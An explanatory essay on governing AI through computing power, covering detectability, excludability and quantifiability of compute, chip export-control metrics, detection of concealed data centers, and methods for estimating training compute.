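# Detectability, Excludability and Quantifiability: Three Criteria for Choosing Where to Govern AI

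## The three criteria and where they come from

Detectability, excludability and quantifiability are three criteria for deciding where in the production of artificial intelligence (AI) a government could usefully intervene. An activity is detectable if outsiders can observe it. A good is excludable if someone can deny a particular party access to it, and a resource is quantifiable if people can measure it and check one another's figures. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) applied these criteria to the things that go into an AI system and concluded that computing power, or "compute", is the easiest of them to govern.

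Compute comes from a long supply chain. It begins at a fabrication plant, or fab, which prints circuits onto silicon wafers, usually to another company's design. The American firm NVIDIA designs the processors that dominate AI work, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. These processors, called AI chips, are specialized for AI and intended for data centers, not for phones or gaming computers. Data center operators install them by the thousand and connect them with high-speed networks. Some operators keep the resulting machine for themselves, while others, known as cloud providers, rent it out over the internet. Their customers include many of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The chain ends with the trained model, a file of learned numbers (its "weights") that anyone with the file and suitable hardware can copy and run.

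Authors divide the supply chain differently. In *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua counted five steps: design, fabrication, assembly and testing, cloud computing, and the training of large models. Some companies operate at more than one step. Google runs a cloud business and owns a frontier lab, and by early 2024 most other large developers either belonged to one of the three big cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) or had signed a partnership with one.

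### Why compute

The case for governing AI through compute requires that compute be an important input to AI and that controlling it be feasible.

The main evidence for the first half is the growth of training runs. Training is the stage when a model learns from data, and inference is the later use of the finished model. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Cheaper chips account for very little of this growth. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so it grew by a factor of about 35 to 90 over the same period. Most of the rest came from developers spending more on larger clusters of chips.

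They kept spending because the returns were fairly predictable. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error on its training task (guessing the next word, for instance) falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. That error does not always predict how well a model will do at a given practical task, where ability can jump. Compute also doesn't track danger in every kind of system. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. The argument therefore applies to large general-purpose models and mostly not to small specialized ones.

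Governments normally regulate how people use a product, not what goes into it, so one could object to regulating AI's inputs. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI as well, but they doubt that these would be enough against the most severe risks. A single copy of a finished model runs on comparatively little hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially after someone has published or stolen the weights. Harm also doesn't have to grow with the scale of use, because one person who gets the design of a new pathogen from a model can pass it on to anybody. Both points favor regulating earlier, while a developer still needs thousands of chips in one place.

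Whether a government can do that is the second half of the case, and it rests on four properties of compute.

The physical size of AI computing makes it detectable. Large-scale training and deployment often require thousands of specialized chips in a high-performance cluster, housed in a large data center that uses a lot of power. One Amazon system of 20,000 NVIDIA chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. However, operators might hide a facility underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data center does not reveal which models it holds.

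Compute is excludable because hardware is physical. Anyone who wants to use an AI chip must possess it or rent time on it, and whoever holds the chip can keep others off it, if necessary by unplugging it. Hackers can break in, but the operator can remove them after discovering them.

Sastry and colleagues hold that computing power is quantifiable because people can easily measure, report and verify it. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has specifications, such as operations per second, memory and the speed of its links to other chips.

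The fourth property is supply chain concentration. A handful of companies dominate several steps in making AI chips, and new suppliers cannot enter quickly. In 2020 TSMC held roughly 90% of the contract market for chips made with the most advanced processes, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC relied on one Dutch company, ASML, for its most advanced lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. According to the full paper, concentration strengthens all three of the other properties, but Heim and colleagues mention only detectability and excludability in their summary of it. The narrower claim is easier to defend because a chip's specifications stay the same however many firms sell it, although having few suppliers makes it easier to count the chips that exist.

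All four describe compute, so applying them to anything else requires more general definitions. Detectability is how reliably an outside party can observe that an activity is happening, including when someone tries to hide it. Excludability is how reliably someone can deny a chosen party access to a thing. Quantifiability is how accurately people can measure the amount of a thing in an agreed unit that others can check. Supply chain concentration is how few suppliers control a stage of production.

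### How compute compares with the alternatives

The four inputs to AI are compute, data, algorithms (the methods and code that turn data into a model) and talent (the people with the skill to combine the other three). Sastry and colleagues rated each input on the four properties. They also rated the trained model, which is an output.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
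|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model (output) | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are expert judgments with no numerical scale, and the reasoning is fuller for some cells than for others. It is strongest on excludability. Data and algorithms are information, so once somebody publishes them, others can copy them at almost no cost, even if the original disappears from the web. The US government, for example, tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets help, but they work poorly across borders. However, the discussion treats data and algorithms together and gives no reason for rating data slightly higher.

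Talent does worst on quantifiability. Citation counts and similar measures partly capture a scientist's output, but they vary by field and favor older researchers, and there is no unit for adding up the expertise of two laboratories. Governing people also raises concerns about rights, such as privacy and freedom of association, that governing machines does not. Still, states have some control over talent because they grant or refuse work and study visas and fund education, so a middling score for excludability seems about right.

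The trained model's row has the most uneven scores. It scores high on concentration because only a few organizations can produce a frontier model. But the finished model is a file, which can be copied in a way that a chip can't. Its owner can guard it, which gives some excludability, but a thief or an insider can still copy it, and a copy running on modest hardware is very hard to find. Concentration among producers is therefore much less useful for governance, because the model can spread without them.

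The table compares inputs with one another and with one output, but it does not rate fabrication, AI chips, cloud computing and frontier labs separately. All the hardware stages share the row for compute, and the evidence for that row's four "highs" comes from different stages. The case for detectability is mostly about large data centers, and the case for excludability is about whoever holds the chips, often a cloud provider. Quantifiability rests largely on chip specifications, and the most striking figures on concentration concern fabs and the machines inside them. The four "highs" therefore do not show that any single stage scores high on all four. For example, a data center may be easy to see from the air while its customers remain unknown, and a chip with precise specifications may still be small enough to smuggle.

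### What the properties are for

A government that can observe, withhold and measure compute still needs a purpose for governing it. Sastry and colleagues group the possible purposes under three "capacities". They developed this scheme by trial and error, basing it partly on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources.

Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Proposals for increasing it range from estimating a company's capabilities using public information about its hardware, which needs no new law, to creating an international registry of AI chips, which would need a lot of new law. Requiring cloud providers and developers to report very large uses of compute falls between the two. Heim and colleagues tie visibility mainly to detectability.

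Allocation means influencing who can build which AI systems, and when, by changing who has compute. Export controls take compute away from a rival country, while a public research cloud gives it to academics who could not pay the market price. Heim and colleagues link this capacity to excludability and quantifiability. The pairing makes sense because allocating compute requires a way to withhold it and a way to measure how much each party has received.

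Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. It includes courts and fines, and also more speculative ideas, such as chips that can form fast connections with only a limited number of other chips, or a training run that cannot start until several parties have entered their cryptographic keys. Chips with such connection limits did not exist when the proposal appeared in 2024.

The capacities overlap in practice. A regulator who cuts off a developer's access to compute for ignoring safety rules is using allocation to enforce them, and must first be able to see the violation. The capacities can also serve good or bad ends. Visibility into a cloud provider's customers could help a safety regulator or a secret police force, and the nineteen co-authors disagree about which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Several of them worked at OpenAI, one of the companies that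 such policies would regulate, and Heim and colleagues describe suspicion about this as healthy.

### Ancestry

Excludability is the oldest of the three ideas and comes from the economics of public goods. Sastry and colleagues classify compute as a private good because it is both excludable and "rival" (one user's use prevents another's). For the contrast with public goods, they cite Paul Samuelson's 1954 article "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", but Samuelson's definition of a collective good doesn't mention exclusion. It requires only that one person's consumption subtract nothing from anyone else's. Let X be the total amount of a good and Xᵢ the amount that person i consumes. For a private good, the individual amounts add up to the total, so X = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ. For a collective good, everyone consumes the whole, so X = Xᵢ for every person i.

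The second property in the modern definition of public goods, non-excludability, comes from Richard Musgrave, a German-born American economist. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the idea from a long footnote of 1939, in which Musgrave observed that when many people pay for a shared service, any one of them can pay less without noticeably shrinking it. Two years later, Musgrave explained that such people get away with it because nobody can exclude them from the benefits. In 1969, Musgrave became the first economist to define public goods by both properties, and the familiar two-by-two table of goods followed in 1973, in a book with Peggy Musgrave.

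Distinguishing rivalry from excludability helps with AI. A chip is both rival and excludable, while a published algorithm is neither. The weights of an unreleased model are excludable as long as the lab keeps the file secret, but they are not rival, because any number of computers could run them at the same time. Rivalry also matters for allocation in a way that excludability alone does not, because computing time used by one project is unavailable to any other.

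Public finance economists such as Musgrave asked whether a seller could keep out people who had not paid, since otherwise the market would fail to supply the good. Export controls have to keep out buyers who are eager to pay and may use intermediaries. A good can therefore be easy to exclude people from in the economists' sense but hard to keep from these buyers.

People applied these ideas to AI hardware only much later. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, was among the first to do so, arguing that hardware and its production are more centralized than software and data, easier to monitor, and less able to escape attempts at control. This argument covers concentration, detectability and something close to excludability, but not quantifiability. Hwang also warned that the advantage might not last, since researchers could find ways to train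 models with less compute, and that worry about access to hardware might push them to look for such ways.

The 2021 forum post *Transformative AI and Compute* credits Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier with identifying three features that might make compute more governable than talent, ideas and data. Anderljung and Belfield later co-authored the 2024 paper with others.

Belfield and Hua gave the clearest early statement of the quantifiability criterion in 2022. Their concern was market power and had little to do with AI safety. A competition authority has to show that a company dominates something and then find a remedy, and they judged compute "more legible and quantifiable" than talent or data. Compute is also easier to divide, because an authority can order a company to sell a data center, but engineers it transfers to a rival may resign. Belfield and Hua considered data difficult to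 measure or compare between companies, whereas the later table, from 2024, rates its quantifiability as medium.

The two sources give different market shares for NVIDIA because they count different products. The Verfassungsblog article includes the basic graphics circuits built into ordinary computers, and gives NVIDIA 20% of the market for graphics processors and Intel 62%. Sastry and colleagues count only graphics processors for data centers, and put NVIDIA's share above 90%.

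Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 paper, made the argument eight months before the paper appeared, in an interview published as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He called cloud computing "another choke point" alongside chipmaking, and drew a distinction that the later ratings omit. He said that a cloud provider can cut off a worrying customer at any moment, whereas a country that has exported the chip itself has "a way harder time".

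## What it takes to detect, exclude and count

Sastry and colleagues explain why compute does well on each criterion, but they give no procedure for scoring anything else. Comparing a chip factory with a cloud provider requires questions that apply to both. The questions below are one reading of the framework, not part of it, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

### Detectability

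To detect an activity, an observer needs a signal, meaning some trace that the activity leaves. A large data center draws electricity and gives off heat, an exported chip leaves shipping documents, and a chip on a network can answer a message. The government that wants the signal is often not the party that receives it. Anyone with satellite images can look for cooling towers, but the utility holds the electricity records, and a survey aircraft needs access to the country's airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list requirements of this kind for each detection method they assess. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.)

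The signal may also not show what a regulator needs to know. The research group Epoch AI maps data centers using permits and satellite images, but it warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports. A detectability score therefore has to specify the target, such as a building, the owner of the chips inside, a customer or a particular training run.

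Any method will miss some cases. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for finding data centers in satellite images that found every site in its sample drawing more than 10 megawatts, but none of the four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that researchers often use as a yardstick. Four sites is a very small sample, but there is reason to expect the same result elsewhere, because smaller data centers can use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

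Looking for AI sites by their power use produces false alarms, because a site with 100 H100s draws about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

When violations are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a country has imported 1,000,000 AI chips and some have been diverted to buyers or countries not allowed to have them. A check flags 90% of the diverted chips and, by mistake, 1% of the rest. In this invented example, the share of flagged chips that were diverted depends heavily on how many chips were diverted in total.

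| | 2% diverted | 0.1% diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | 18,000 | 900 |
| Diverted chips missed | 2,000 | 100 |
| False alarms | 9,800 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 65% | 8% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. With 2% of chips diverted, an investigator who follows up an alarm will usually find a diverted chip. With 0.1% diverted, eleven out of twelve alarms lead to an honest owner. The share of alarms that are true is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of chips diverted, s is the share of diverted chips flagged and f is the share of other chips flagged. With these error rates, that share is below half when less than about 1.1% of chips are diverted.

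A second check removes most of the false alarms. If investigators apply another test with the same error rates to the 10,890 chips flagged in the right-hand column, about 810 diverted chips and 100 that were not diverted remain flagged, so 89% of the alarms are correct. However, the two tests together miss 190 of the 1,000 diverted chips, up from 100 with one test.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend this kind of layering in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Their first layer would be a cheap, continuous check on location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, and a fast enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. Video tours or visits would follow if something looked wrong. However, the 89% figure depends on the two tests failing independently, and a smuggler would try to make them fail together. Forged serial numbers, for instance,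 might get past both a document check and a video tour.

Error rates also depend on how hard people try to hide. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that after the real servers had gone to China, the conspirators set out non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can respond by testing whether the machines run, which makes a convincing fake more expensive.

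Making hiding more expensive is worthwhile even if some people still get through, so detectability also depends on how much hiding costs and who can afford it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. A company would struggle to generate that much in secret, but a government might manage it, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce power on this scale. Spreading the work over many small sites is a cheaper way to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) says that inspections for undeclared clusters are getting harder as this approach becomes more successful.

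### Excludability

Denying access requires someone who can refuse it. For a new AI chip, this may be the seller or the government that licenses the export. After delivery, it is whoever holds the chip. NVIDIA can refuse to sell to a customer, but it has much less control over who buys the chips from that customer. It sells some chips directly to their users, while others pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. Under US rules, NVIDIA is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

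An exporter can investigate a buyer's ownership before a sale and decline the order, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that this screening cannot serve as ongoing monitoring, and that diverted chips are hard to trace or recover. Sastry and colleagues discuss a design that would allow exclusion after the sale. Each chip would carry a digital license that a regulator renews periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if its license expired. They call this kind of enforcement highly speculative and warn that attackers could hijack the mechanism to disable computers.

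It also matters whether whoever controls access can correct a mistake. As Heim pointed out, approving the wrong customer is much easier to undo in the cloud than after an export. Mistaken refusals are less of a problem because a cloud provider can reopen the account and a government can approve the sale later, although by then the buyer may have gone to a competitor.

Finally, a refusal to sell achieves little if the buyer can easily get something similar. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, compares medical masks with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China dominated both markets. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and Chinese export curbs emptied American shelves. But China's power to deny masks lasted only months, because American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within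 a year. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to reach production.

A score for excludability should therefore come with a time period. It should also come with a quantity, because a small amount may be enough for the use that worries the regulator. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most dangerous uses of compute, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptionally large amount. Someone who is refused 50,000 chips might need only a few hundred, bought at home or smuggled in.

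### Quantifiability

Counting the chips in a room involves little error. Estimating the work they did last month involves more, because the usual method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and their utilization, which is the fraction of top speed they reached. A cloud provider can get the number of chips and the running time from its bills, and the top speed from the specifications, but if it cannot measure utilization, it has to assume a figure. A provider that assumes 40% when the truth is 30% will overstate the total by a third.

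A figure is also more useful if someone other than whoever reported it can check it. An auditor can compare a cloud provider's report with the hours it billed. But a customer who splits a project among four providers will look small in all four reports, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to catch fraud.

Chips raise a similar problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, has records of companies' past shipments, but these do not show which chips are in a given building today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but data centers in one special authorization program must keep them and report to BIS twice a year.

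An accurate, checkable number can still measure the wrong thing. Sastry and colleagues describe training compute as only a rough proxy for what a model can do, partly because later improvements that need little compute can change its abilities. Even for compute, the right unit depends on the question. A regulator needs the total number of operations to determine whether a past training run broke a legal limit, but needs a company's capacity, in operations per second, to determine what it could train next month.

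### How the criteria depend on one another

Exclusion depends on detection. A ban on selling chips to a particular country may fail if nobody notices the sellers who break it.

Totals also depend on detection. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips, or about 5%, unaccounted for. If each of those chips were about as powerful as an H100, a million would fill a hundred clusters of 10,000, roughly the size at which satellite detection starts to fail. An inventory accurate to within a few percent could therefore still leave out the clusters an inspector most wants to find.

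Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities. According to Avellar and Grunewald, this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a wider range of evidence about each country's nuclear capabilities.

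Good records in turn make detection easier. An inspector needs a list of the chips that should be in a building to confirm that the right ones are there. Even rough numbers help. If a company has bought 20,000 chips and its only data center has room for 2,000, the inspector has reason to investigate before checking any serial numbers.

Exclusion can also reduce the need for detection. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went to a monitored facility, governments would have to search for hidden stock only once, when their agreement began. But tighter exclusion may also make the remaining activity harder to detect, because a company that has been refused chips has a much stronger reason to conceal any it obtains than one that can buy them openly.

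### What a rating can express

Whether one low score rules out a stage depends on what the government wants to do there. A rule requiring companies to report large training runs needs detection and measurement, but it can work even if nobody can stop the runs. A quota also needs exclusion. A complete ban needs detection and exclusion, but it can work with imprecise measurement because any amount is a violation. Averaging the scores would hide these differences, since an exact count of chips does not make up for a seller's inability to refuse a customer.

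Strength at one stage can sometimes make up for weakness at another. Officials who cannot find a small data center may still be able to track its chips from the factory. Heavy penalties can also partly compensate for weak detection, at least against a company with a lot to lose, but they do less to deter a front company that its owners plan to abandon.

Sastry and colleagues use the grades "high", "medium" and "low", which give an order but not the distance between grades. A stage might earn a "medium" because a method works moderately well against everyone, or because it works very well against careless people and not at all against careful ones. These two cases call for different policies. The grades also don't show how much compute is involved or when the rating was made.

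Avellar and Grunewald use the same three words to rate the effectiveness of ten verification methods. They rate on-site inspections "high", even though they also describe the alleged trick with the replica servers. They also rate the location check "high", although it does not work until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network. Both ratings are reasonable as comparisons with alternatives such as checking export documents, which rates "low", but they would mislead a reader who took "high" to mean "hard to evade".

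Koopmanschap and Barten propose a more informative measure, the enforcement breaking point, which is the amount of compute below which a policy stops being effective. They assess detection methods for four sizes of facility, from 100 to 100,000 H100s, with and without concealment. If nobody is hiding, most facilities are detectable down to about 10,000 H100s, but if somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A rating in this form gives both the size of the target and the effort made to conceal it. It can look more certain than it is, because, as they acknowledge, the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

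### Why concentration helps

All three tasks take less work when there are few suppliers. Inspectors have fewer sites to watch, officials have fewer sellers to instruct, and auditors have fewer accounts to compare. This matters to an agency as small as BIS. The Trump administration requested a 2027 budget of $450 million for the agency, and Avellar and Grunewald do not expect even that to close the gap between its resources and its duties.

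Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, so a government that wanted to track or halt production would have three companies to deal with. Their output would also provide an independent check on how many AI chips other companies say they have made. This advantage shrinks further down the supply chain, because the few major distributors of AI chips sell to numerous small resellers around the world, and it is hard to enforce an instruction among so many.

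Political scientists had studied the power that comes from such bottlenecks before the compute framework appeared. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to connect to whatever everyone else already uses. A government with authority over a hub can gather information from what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch many. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

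A country can have one of these effects without the other. Banks send one another payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative that by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its allies could both obtain information from SWIFT and exclude banks from it, as long as they agreed among themselves. The internet gave the United States only the panopticon effect. About 300 cables carry 97% of the traffic between continents, and American companies run many of the most popular services, so US intelligence agencies could collect enormous amounts of data. But the US government had no legal means to make those companies cut off other countries, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests better.

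The panopticon effect corresponds roughly to detectability, and the chokepoint effect to excludability. Quantifiability has no counterpart, perhaps because a government can read a message or block a bank without counting anything. More importantly, Sastry and colleagues treat the criteria mainly as properties of compute, while Farrell and Newman treat the effects as powers of a particular state. That state needs jurisdiction over the hub and institutions that can use it. SWIFT is headquartered near Brussels, yet the European Union had nothing like the US Treasury's sanctions office and could not exploit the network in the same way.

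A stage can therefore be excludable for one government and not for another. Where several countries share control, they have to cooperate. Advanced chips, for example, depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

### How concentration can backfire

A company that dominates a market is in one sense easy to regulate, but it is also well placed to resist regulation. A firm that sells most of the world's AI chips will bear most of the cost of any restriction on selling them, so it has a reason to lobby, and it has the money to do so. A thousand small sellers would find it harder to organize. Farrell and Newman observe that domestic opposition can prevent a state from using a hub that it otherwise controls. The regulator may also come to rely on the company for information. NVIDIA, for example, is developing its own software for locating chips, and its servers will time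 the replies.

Other countries may also control bottlenecks. For Fishman, a true chokepoint must allow a country to hurt its target much more than itself, and the clearest example is China's control of rare earths, which it can use against the United States. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and earned roughly $3.4 billion from exporting them and their magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of the American supply of neodymium, just one of these metals, would cost the US economy more than $600 billion. This comparison leaves out what China would lose if its customers permanently switched suppliers, but the imbalance is still very large. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, other countries are now using the kind of economic pressure on the United States that it readily used on them.

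Using a chokepoint also encourages people to build a way around it. When the US cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from global supply chains, it seems to have prompted China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Sastry and colleagues list this incentive as a drawback of export controls on AI chips.

Countries that were not the target may also react. After the United States imposed financial sanctions on Russia in 2014, China concluded that it could be next, and in 2015 it launched a payment system for its own currency. About 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries now take part. Fishman does not consider the system a serious threat to the dollar and says China does not need it to be one. It is a form of insurance that could handle payments on a meaningful scale if the United States ever cut China off.

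## How computing power is measured

Regulators can compare two data centers by counting chips if both use the same chip. Otherwise, they need a unit of computation, usually the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal places. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, and a cluster's total speed is the sum of its chips' speeds. The total number of operations in a training run depends on how fast the cluster ran and for how long.

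*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) abbreviates the total number of operations as FLOP and the number of operations per second as FLOPS, a common convention that is easy to misread. The two differ as kilometers differ from kilometers per hour, so a slow cluster can train a large model if it runs for long enough.

Many policy proposals limit both the size of a training run and the speed of a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals related to international AI agreements, of which four give numerical limits and three of those four limit both. One of the three would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations and clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second. At 40% utilization, the fastest legal cluster would need about eight years to reach the banned total, so inspectors would have a long time to notice the run. All four proposals measure training in operations,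 but the limits above which they would ban it range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

### The speed of a chip

Manufacturers publish a peak speed for each chip, but this speed depends on the number format, meaning how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses to store each number. NVIDIA's H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. US export controls need one score that covers every format, and BIS calls this score total processing performance (TPP).

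AI chips spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. The basic step is a "multiply-accumulate", in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations, so the formula begins with a 2:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

An exporter calculates this for each format the chip supports and takes the highest result. At 16 bits, the H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second (half of 989 trillion), and 2 × 494.5 × 16 is about 15,800. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore keeps a chip's score from depending on which format its maker quotes the speed for.

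The calculation uses the chip's speed on "dense" matrices, as CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to the controls. Some chips can skip zeros, so manufacturers often advertise a doubled speed for matrices in which half the numbers are zero. Using that figure for the H100 would give a TPP of about 31,600.

A chip's TPP can also change during production. Manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a finished chip may have a lower TPP than the same silicon had when it left the fab. A package that combines several pieces of silicon has a higher TPP than any one of them.

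### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, used an earlier version of this score with a threshold of 4,800. They also set a threshold for interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The controls applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so a manufacturer could exempt a chip by lowering either its score or its interconnect speed below the threshold.

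NVIDIA lowered the interconnect speed to make the A800 and H800, which were legal to sell in China. BIS came to believe that such chips could be "nearly comparable" to restricted ones for training AI models. Some evidence supports this view. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, that the Chinese company DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s for its V3 model.

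The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the criteria a year after the first controls. It dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and simplified the calculations, after one commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule. CSET describes the new measure, total processing performance (TPP), as extremely similar to the old score, with more detail to help companies comply.

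Dropping interconnect speed as a criterion left another loophole. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS also wanted to stop companies from matching the power of restricted chips by buying a larger number of smaller ones. Lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 would have covered those smaller chips, but also gaming chips and discontinued products that the government did not want to control.

BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip now needed a regular license for export to certain countries if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4.

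If a designer split an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is below 4,800. But each would also have only a quarter of the H100's area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a license. To get the density below 5.92 without losing speed, the designer would have to spread each small chip over more than 667 square millimeters, using over three times as much silicon for the same computing power. Adding stacks of memory would not help, because they do not count toward the area. Putting several small chips on one circuit board would not help either, because the rule adds up their performance.

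Controls under the 2023 rule also depend on whether a company designed or marketed the chip for data centers. Officials may have to judge this from advertisements and data sheets rather than by measurement. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are controlled only if their TPP is 4,800 or more, and those controls are lighter.

The weakness of the 2022 rule was that one of its two numbers was easy to reduce without making the chip much worse at training. The measurements were never in dispute, and NVIDIA and BIS could agree on how fast an H800 was while disagreeing about whether China should have it.

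### Two ways to estimate a training run

Developers normally estimate the total number of operations in a training run from the hardware or from the model, rather than counting them one by one. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for companies that offer general-purpose AI models.

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilization

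For example, the Commission estimates the compute behind a language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. Multiplying this total by 3,600 seconds per hour, 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 50% gives about 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

Utilization is usually the least certain of the four. It is below 100% because parts of a chip sit idle until data arrives from memory or an earlier calculation finishes. Erben and colleagues report that it ranges from 20% to 60% when companies train language models. Across that range, the total for the Commission's example would vary from 2.6 × 10²³ to 7.9 × 10²³, a factor of three.

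The second method needs no information about the hardware:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backward through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or about 7.5 × 10²² operations for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

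This formula can be quite accurate. Erben and colleagues apply it to Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, and get 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Most of Meta's training examples were fairly short, at around 8,000 tokens. The error would grow with much longer texts, because the formula leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the others.

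The estimate of training compute also needs adjusting for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is twenty times too high.

The two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models with enough published information to try both. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the difference was at most about twofold. The difference was probably larger than that for some of the 23 models, since the standard deviation was 0.68.

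Such errors matter little for a model far above or below a legal limit, but they can determine whether a model near the limit is counted as exceeding it. The Commission allows companies to choose either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The two methods might also give results on opposite sides of the threshold, such as 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues recommended that companies report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), but the final guidelines do not require this.

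### Which operations count

The formulas do not specify which computing work to count toward a model's total. Companies run many experiments before the final training run, and they often use other models to produce data or grade answers. The rules for counting this work can change the total more than any measurement error.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, with a list of exceptions. Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule. They would count work that directly updates the final model, plus work that depends on the model's state during training, such as having the model play against itself.

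| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the final model's parameters | Count | Count |
| Generating private training data that other models could reuse | Count | Exclude |
| Generating training data that is publicly available | Exclude | Exclude |
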